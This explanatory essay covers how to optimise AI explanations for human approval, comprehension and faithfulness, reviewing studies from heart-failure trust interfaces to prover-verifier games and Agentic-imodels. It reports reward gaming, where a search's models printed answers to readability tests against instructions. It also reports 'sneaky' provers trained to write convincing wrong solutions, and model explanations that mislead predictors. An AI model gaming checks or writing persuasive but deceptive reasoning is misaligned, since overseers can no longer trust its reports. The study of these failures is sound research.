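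Researchers can test faithfulness without asking anyone's opinion. If the explanation is a small model, they can measure how often its predictions match those of the original model. If it is a list of important features, they can remove or replace those features and see whether the prediction changes, then do the same with the features rated unimportant. For example, if an explanation attributes a refusal to missed payments, changing the number of missed payments should usually affect the prediction. This test can mislead when features interact, since changing one may have no effect unless another changes too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, so measuring faithfulness remains an open problem.

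The bank's trees need no such test while officers read them directly, but a summary or list of reasons beside a tree would.

Optimising approval makes the difference between the two properties more important. Suppose that people's approval of an explanation is the sum of how much it informs them and how appealing it is, and that these vary independently and follow normal distributions. If a search finds an explanation with one more point of approval, the expected gain in information is

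σ²_info / (σ²_info + σ²_appeal),

where σ²_info and σ²_appeal are the variances of the two parts among the candidates. If both parts vary equally, half of the gain is information. If appeal has three times the standard deviation, only a tenth is. Letting a search change the tone, colours and layout adds to the variation in appeal, so a more flexible search can end up with a larger share of charm. If informative explanations are also more tiring to read, the search may even reduce the information.

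Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that revealed the bias. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue because people also use explanations to justify themselves and persuade others. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), training language models on human approval may create the same conflict between plausibility and faithfulness.

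### A system that learned to win trust

Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018), in *What is Interpretable?*, built a system whose explicit objective was users' trust. They trained a neural network on the records of 30,389 heart-failure patients to predict who would die within a year. Their interface could present different sequences of evidence about the network. This evidence included the network's accuracy, the data behind it, small decision trees that imitated it, and a tool for changing a patient's details and seeing the effect on predicted risk. Doctors rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5.

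The system treated each sequence as an option with an unknown average rating, and chose between them with an algorithm called UCB1. In its standard form, this picks the sequence with the highest value of

average rating + √(2 log *n* / *nⱼ*),

where *n* is the total number of ratings and *nⱼ* is the number for sequence *j*. The second term is a bonus for sequences with few ratings, like the one in MACHOP's formula for choosing Sudoku comparisons. As it shrinks, the algorithm increasingly presents the sequences that inspire the most confidence.

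Fourteen doctors took part, and 30 machine-learning experts predicted how an average doctor would respond. The experts expected doctors to be most confident after seeing all the general evidence except the network's training method, but four other sequences of evidence made doctors more confident. The longest sequence left them less confident than some shorter ones did. For individual patients, doctors gained more confidence from changing the patient's details than from learning whether the patient had survived, although the experts had expected the opposite.

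These results are a good argument for asking users instead of guessing, but the sample was too small for firm conclusions, as Lahav and colleagues acknowledge. If each doctor rated one general sequence, the bonus for a sequence with two ratings would be √(2 log 14 / 2), or about 1.6. The researchers had rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, so this bonus would outweigh any difference in confidence, and the algorithm would still have been exploring.

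Recruiting more doctors would not fix the objective, which rewarded doctors' confidence in the network whether or not that confidence was justified. Nobody tested whether the doctors could predict the network's output, spot its errors or treat patients better. If the network had been no better than chance, reporting its accuracy would presumably have lowered the doctors' ratings, so the algorithm would have learned to omit it. Even with the real network, the system received little reward for reporting whether patients survived, although those outcomes help doctors judge how far to trust the network's predictions.

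A better reward would depend on what doctors do with the predictions. The researchers could show doctors past cases with the outcomes hidden, and reward a sequence when doctors accept a correct prediction or reject a wrong one. Persuading doctors to trust every prediction would then not increase the reward.

### Why preferences still matter

Lahav and colleagues reasonably reply that a model doctors understand but won't use helps nobody. Their network ranked patients slightly better than the risk score clinicians already used (an AUC of 0.725 compared with 0.693), and that improvement would be lost if doctors distrusted the network. Doctors must also be able to justify their decisions. The bank's officers may likewise ignore an excellent decision tree if it is tedious to read.

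Preferences also provide information about how much effort people will make. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation or follow advice, and they recommend measuring both alongside performance. A quiz can make a bank's officers read a tree carefully for ten minutes, but the bank can't learn from it whether they will do so every day.

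The practical question is how much weight preferences should have. Silva and colleagues tried one answer in a second study. Their system kept one set of probabilities for choosing the formats a person liked, *P*, and another for choosing the formats with which they made few mistakes, *T*. It mixed them by

λ*P* + (1 − λ)*T*,

where λ was the estimated probability that the person would take the correct turn. Suppose someone's feedback gives sentences a probability of 0.6 and trees 0.1, but their mistakes suggest 0.2 and 0.7. If they have an 80% chance of turning correctly, the system picks a sentence with probability 0.52 and a tree with probability 0.22. If the chance is only 30%, these become 0.32 and 0.52. The system thus indulges people when mistakes are unlikely.

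Sixty people each compared this mixed system with one of four alternatives. With the mixed system, they accepted less bad advice and took more direct routes than with a system that considered only their preferences, even though the preference-only system got more positive feedback during the drive. The mixed system also did better than random formats, but it did not differ significantly from a system that considered only mistakes or from one that always used sentences. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that optimising preference alone is harmful than that including preference helps. If the researchers divided people evenly, each comparison had only 15 participants, so they could have missed moderate differences.

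The bank couldn't copy this formula directly, because the system had the correct turn for every junction, while nobody knows whether a new applicant will repay. The bank can measure mistakes only on past loans, and has to choose its tree before the officers use it on new ones.

### Building and checking a combined objective

The bank could start with a comprehension test modelled on the one in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025). They tested 271 people on a system that recommended restaurants to groups of friends. Participants answered two questions about what the system would recommend, two about what change would alter a recommendation, and two about whether a recommendation was correct. They also rated their own understanding before and after the test.

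Written explanations, with or without charts, did not significantly improve test scores or final self-ratings. People answered 72% of the questions correctly on average, and their self-ratings fell after they had tried to answer them. The bank should therefore ask officers for their preferences after they have used each tree on realistic cases, when they have a better idea of what they don't understand.

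Scores for different types of question need adjusting before the bank combines them. Without explanations, people got 82% of the error-detection questions right and 73% of the prediction questions. But error detection had only two possible answers, while the other questions had at least four. A simple correction for guessing is

comprehension = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing).

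With four options for the prediction questions, both scores become 0.64, so the apparent advantage disappears. The score on questions about what would change a recommendation falls from 52% to 0.36. The bank should report this score separately, because knowing what would change a recommendation is the skill an officer most needs when advising rejected applicants.

It also needs a decision test that includes cases the tree gets wrong. One possible measure is

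reliance = ½ × (share of correct predictions accepted + share of wrong predictions rejected).

For the meals, this gives 0.705 with similar meals and 0.645 with ingredient lists, a clearer difference than in overall accuracy. The bank could change the equal weights if accepting a bad loan costs more than refusing a good one. Its past loans are an imperfect test because they include only applicants it approved.

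Adding preference and comprehension would let a high score on one offset a low score on the other. In this invented example, preference is the probability that an officer picks the tree over the bank's current tree.

| Tree | Preference | Comprehension | Equal weights | 70% preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.725 | **0.795** |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | **0.750** | 0.730 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.675 | 0.605 |

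Tree A wins if preference has 70% of the weight, although officers understand it worst. A limit avoids this:

maximise preference, subject to comprehension ≥ 0.75, reliance ≥ *r* and error rate ≤ *e*.

If all three trees meet the other limits, this selects tree B. Preference then decides only between trees that officers can use properly. Any added text would also have to pass a faithfulness test before officers see it, because their approval can't show that it is faithful.

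Testing every candidate on people would be too slow, so the bank would have to fit comprehension and reliance scores to a sample of trees, much as Virgolin and colleagues fitted a score to their quiz. Because a search can exploit errors in these scores too, the bank should first add some deliberately bad candidates, such as a tidy tree with meaningless features or a fluent but uninformative explanation. If the combined objective ranks these highly, it needs more data or different measures.

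The final check is a randomised trial with officers who did not help to build the scores. Each group would use a tree chosen by a different criterion: the combined objective, preference alone, comprehension and reliance without preference, or size. All groups would judge the same past applications, with the outcomes hidden. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the meal experiment (63% versus 48%), each group would need about 170 judgments of cases the tree gets wrong, or 17 officers judging ten such cases each. More officers would be needed if they differ greatly in how often they question the tree.

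The bank should then record how often officers still consult their tree a few months later. If the tree from the combined objective leads to no better decisions than the tree from comprehension and reliance alone, but officers use it more often, including their preferences will have been worthwhile.

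## Can language models be trained to be readable, and judge for users?

The bank could also have a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assess applications and write out its reasoning. Developers could train the model to write more readably. A language model could also take the comprehension test in place of the officers, which would make it practical to score thousands of trees.

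### Rewarding a single language

Many language models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers, which takes no account of how the steps read. R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in this way, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the successor model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an additional reward:

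language consistency = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this to the reward for correct answers.

To measure the extra reward's effect, DeepSeek trained a smaller model with and without it. The model increasingly mixed languages during training without the reward, but its language consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left scores on a mathematics benchmark about the same and slightly lowered scores on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek justified the drop by saying that people prefer the more readable output. But the comparison measured only language consistency and benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how much better people could follow the reasoning.

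The share of English words is only a proxy for readability, much like the number of nodes in a tree, and fluent English nonsense would earn the full reward. But a more sophisticated reward has its own risks. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how R1 developed from earlier work, DeepSeek did not use a neural network to reward R1-Zero because the model might have learned to exploit the network's mistakes. Counting words is crude, but it is a hard test to cheat when the goal is to check which language a text is in.

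### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a reward closer to what readers need. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. They first trained a model only to get correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

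Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they were slower with solutions from the trained model than with solutions from before this training, and made nearly twice as many errors. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

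The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions and the verifier scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has two steps:

1. Train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that do so.

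The next verifier is trained on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that works in one round is less likely to work in the next.

The reward depends on *V*′, a solution's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. If *V*′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If *V*′ is positive, the reward is *V*′ for a solution that fits the role and −*V*′ for one that doesn't. The table shows an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 1.5.

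| Solution | Verifier's score | *V*′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

A model in the helpful role can earn less for an unconvincing correct solution than for a fairly convincing incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward deliberately, and also tried one that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect this was because helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

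By the end of training, the prover solved considerably more problems, and contractors judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as solutions from before training. They became worse at judging its sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds up, the training that produces clear solutions also produces a model that is good at misleading people.

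OpenAI reports that the legible model's accuracy improved half as much as that of the model trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their final accuracies at 60% and 80% respectively, which would mean that both models started at around 40%.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the loss might come from using the same text both to find the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee separated these jobs by training one model, the solver, only for correct answers and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier could check them. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. Part of that gap may exist because their version didn't let the prover reason before it wrote its solution. The translated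 solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee did not test them on people.

Neither method makes the text faithful to how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues point out that a legible solution lets a reader check the answer but needn't reveal how the model found it. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting what the solver computed. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It matters more in lending, where a translator could attribute a refusal to missed payments when it depended on the applicant's postcode.

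The method also needs problems with known answers, which the bank has only for loans it granted.

### Approval and prediction

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help people predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

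For each explanation, language models wrote related questions, and people inferred the model's answers where the explanation allowed it. The measure is

precision = (inferences that match the model's answer) / (questions where people could infer an answer).

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision ranged from 77% to 84%, depending on the model and on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. The measure can detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

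Other participants rated how plausible the explanations were, based on whether they were factually correct and logical. Among four explanations of the same question, plausibility correlated only very weakly with precision, at about 0.01 to 0.02. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more informative about what the models will do.

They argue that noise can't explain a correlation of only 0.02 between plausibility and precision, since different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of almost 0.4. But the precision estimates were noisy too. People could typically infer answers to only about six of the ten related questions, which gives a standard error of 16 percentage points if the true precision is 80%. The true correlation could therefore be higher, but the study still gives no support for using approval to measure how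 well people can predict a model.

A more recent study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), found a similar gap between people's impressions and their performance. In it, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Chance could easily produce an accuracy difference that small with 700 questions. Some explanations were persuasive but uninformative. One volunteer, for example, switched from a correct prediction to an incorrect one because of a comparison in the explanation that didn't determine GPT-4's next answer.

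Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report better results for 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Predictors then guessed each model's answer about a similar case that differed in at most two features. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

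For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, they provide 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, a gain of 27%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides, beyond what an outsider could guess.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. An officer who relied on such an explanation would confidently predict the wrong decision.

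The predictors were five language models, so the gains may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth tested both kinds of predictor, and explanations raised people's accuracy by two percentage points and language models' accuracy by about 15 or 30, depending on the model. Part of the language models' gain may come from guessing more often, because they could apparently decline to guess and people could not. But the language models agreed with people's predictions only about 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so they were poor substitutes for these volunteers.

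### Models for machines to read

*Agentic-imodels*, published by Chandan Singh, Yan Shuo Tan and colleagues in May 2026, uses a language model's reading ability as a design objective. The work is meant to help AI agents that analyse data, so the intended reader is a language model.

Every candidate model has to print a text description of itself, such as

*y* = 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01.

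GPT-4o sees only this text and answers questions about the model, such as what it predicts when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97), which feature matters most, or what input would give a certain output. The score is the share GPT-4o answers correctly. Researchers can use it to compare a tree with an equation, which they can't do by counting nodes.

A coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, then searches for better models. It rewrites the program that fits and prints the model, measures accuracy on 65 datasets and readability on 43 tests, records the results, and tries another idea. Nine runs produced 467 new kinds of model. The researchers kept 157 further tests hidden from the agent, and the table shows the share of these that models passed. The accuracy rank is a model's average position among all the models, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

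| Model | Accuracy rank | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a black box | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM, from the search | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, from the search | 0.36 | 80% |
| Linear regression and a small tree | 0.60–0.82 | 66–69% |

HingeEBM was almost as accurate as the black box, and GPT-4o could read it slightly better than a linear regression. In complete analyses of 13 research questions, four agents scored 8% to 73% higher for correctness, completeness and clarity with access to ten of the new models than with standard tools. The weakest agent gained the most. Telling agents to use existing packages of readable models made little difference, so the instruction to use a particular package does not by itself explain the improvement. But GPT-4o graded both these analyses and the readability tests, so any quirk in how it reads could have raised both results.

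The search also produced some models that exploited the score by printing answers to the 43 tests in their descriptions, even though the instructions forbade this. The researchers caught these models because they did much worse on the hidden tests, without which the search would have appeared to succeed.

The printed text can also differ from the model. HingeEBM, for example, predicts from bent lines but prints a single slope for each feature. Eight of the ten models that the researchers examined closely had some display that the agent had designed separately from the predictor. In such cases the printout is a post-hoc explanation, and the bank would have to test its faithfulness to the model before officers relied on it.

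### An automated score that matched people

Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could read their models. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) compared an automated score with human data. They studied units, the small parts of an image-recognition network that each respond to some pictures more than others. A unit that responds only to dog faces is easier to understand than one that responds to an odd mixture of pictures.

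In the human test, people see pictures that a unit responds to strongly and pictures that it responds to weakly. They then pick which of two new pictures would get the stronger response. The automated version replaces the person with a program that measures how similar pictures look, which its developers had trained on human judgments. For each new picture, it computes

Δ = (average similarity to the strong examples) − (average similarity to the weak examples).

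The probability of picking correctly is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Δ_strong − Δ_weak))),

where Δ_strong is for the new picture with the stronger response, Δ_weak is for the other one, and α controls how confident the program is. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with similarity in place of utility. A unit's score is its average P over 20 pairs of pictures.

The researchers compared these scores with people's results on 767 units from nine networks. The correlation was 0.98 for the networks' averages and 0.80 for individual units. About 30 people judged each unit, so the human results were imprecise, and even a perfect score would have reached a correlation of only about 0.82 for individual units.

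Zimmermann and colleagues then picked untested units that the score predicted would be easiest and hardest to understand. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones. The correlation was 0.85, though leaving out the units in the middle tends to raise a correlation. Simpler measures had failed to predict how easy a unit was to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which supplied the human data, found no meaningful relation between this and how sparsely a unit responded.

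Because their score doesn't require human raters, Zimmermann and colleagues could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars. More accurate networks tended to have units that were harder to understand, with a correlation of about −0.5. The researchers hope that developers will eventually train networks to maximise a version of the score. Their tests don't show that the score would remain accurate under such training, because none of the networks they tested had been optimised for it.

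### When a simulated judge is valid

A model that judges for users must at least agree with people, but how closely it agrees depends on the task. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with their annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Those annotators had passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies. Hong and Roth's volunteers simply guessed what the model would answer, and agreement was much lower. A bank that wants to simulate busy officers can't rely on results from trained annotators.

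Agreement between language models is weaker evidence. In *Agentic-imodels*, scores from GPT-4o correlated at 0.83 and 0.85 with scores from two other language models, but all three may share abilities and habits that people lack. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 study by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, for example, three language models made the same prediction about 85% of the time when they simulated text classifiers. Yet on several datasets, a simulator could predict over 70% of a classifier's answers from the category names alone, without any explanation. The simulators seem to have mostly solved the classification task themselves, so adding explanations changed little.

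When the category names were hidden, an "explanation" that only revealed which label stood for which category beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend that any such test include an empty explanation like this one, use several simulators, and cover more cases that the classifier gets wrong. If the bank asked a language model to simulate its trees, it should include cases where the tree contradicts common sense. Otherwise the language model could score well by guessing who is likely to default.

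A language model may also find different things easy than people do. It can quickly add up 20 weighted features, while most officers would need a calculator, so a search could add many terms to a model without lowering its score. A judge that reads only text also can't reward a good drawing, although people in the animal survey strongly preferred drawn trees to indented text. Using a weaker judge may help, as it did in the prover–verifier game, but a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Making a language model weaker also doesn't give it the same weaknesses as a person.

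Even a judge that predicts the average person perfectly could, like any average score, rate two trees equal when half the officers can't use one of them. Running the judge many times doesn't solve this, because random variation in its answers doesn't represent lasting differences between officers. The random weights that Greco and colleagues gave their simulated users in *PREF-XAI* don't solve it either, because they aren't based on real people's preferences.

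The bank could use a language model to discard clearly unreadable trees, after checking the model's judgments against those of officers on a varied set of trees. The bank would need to make this comparison separately for experienced and new staff, and repeat it on trees from the end of the search, where the model's mistakes are most likely to matter.
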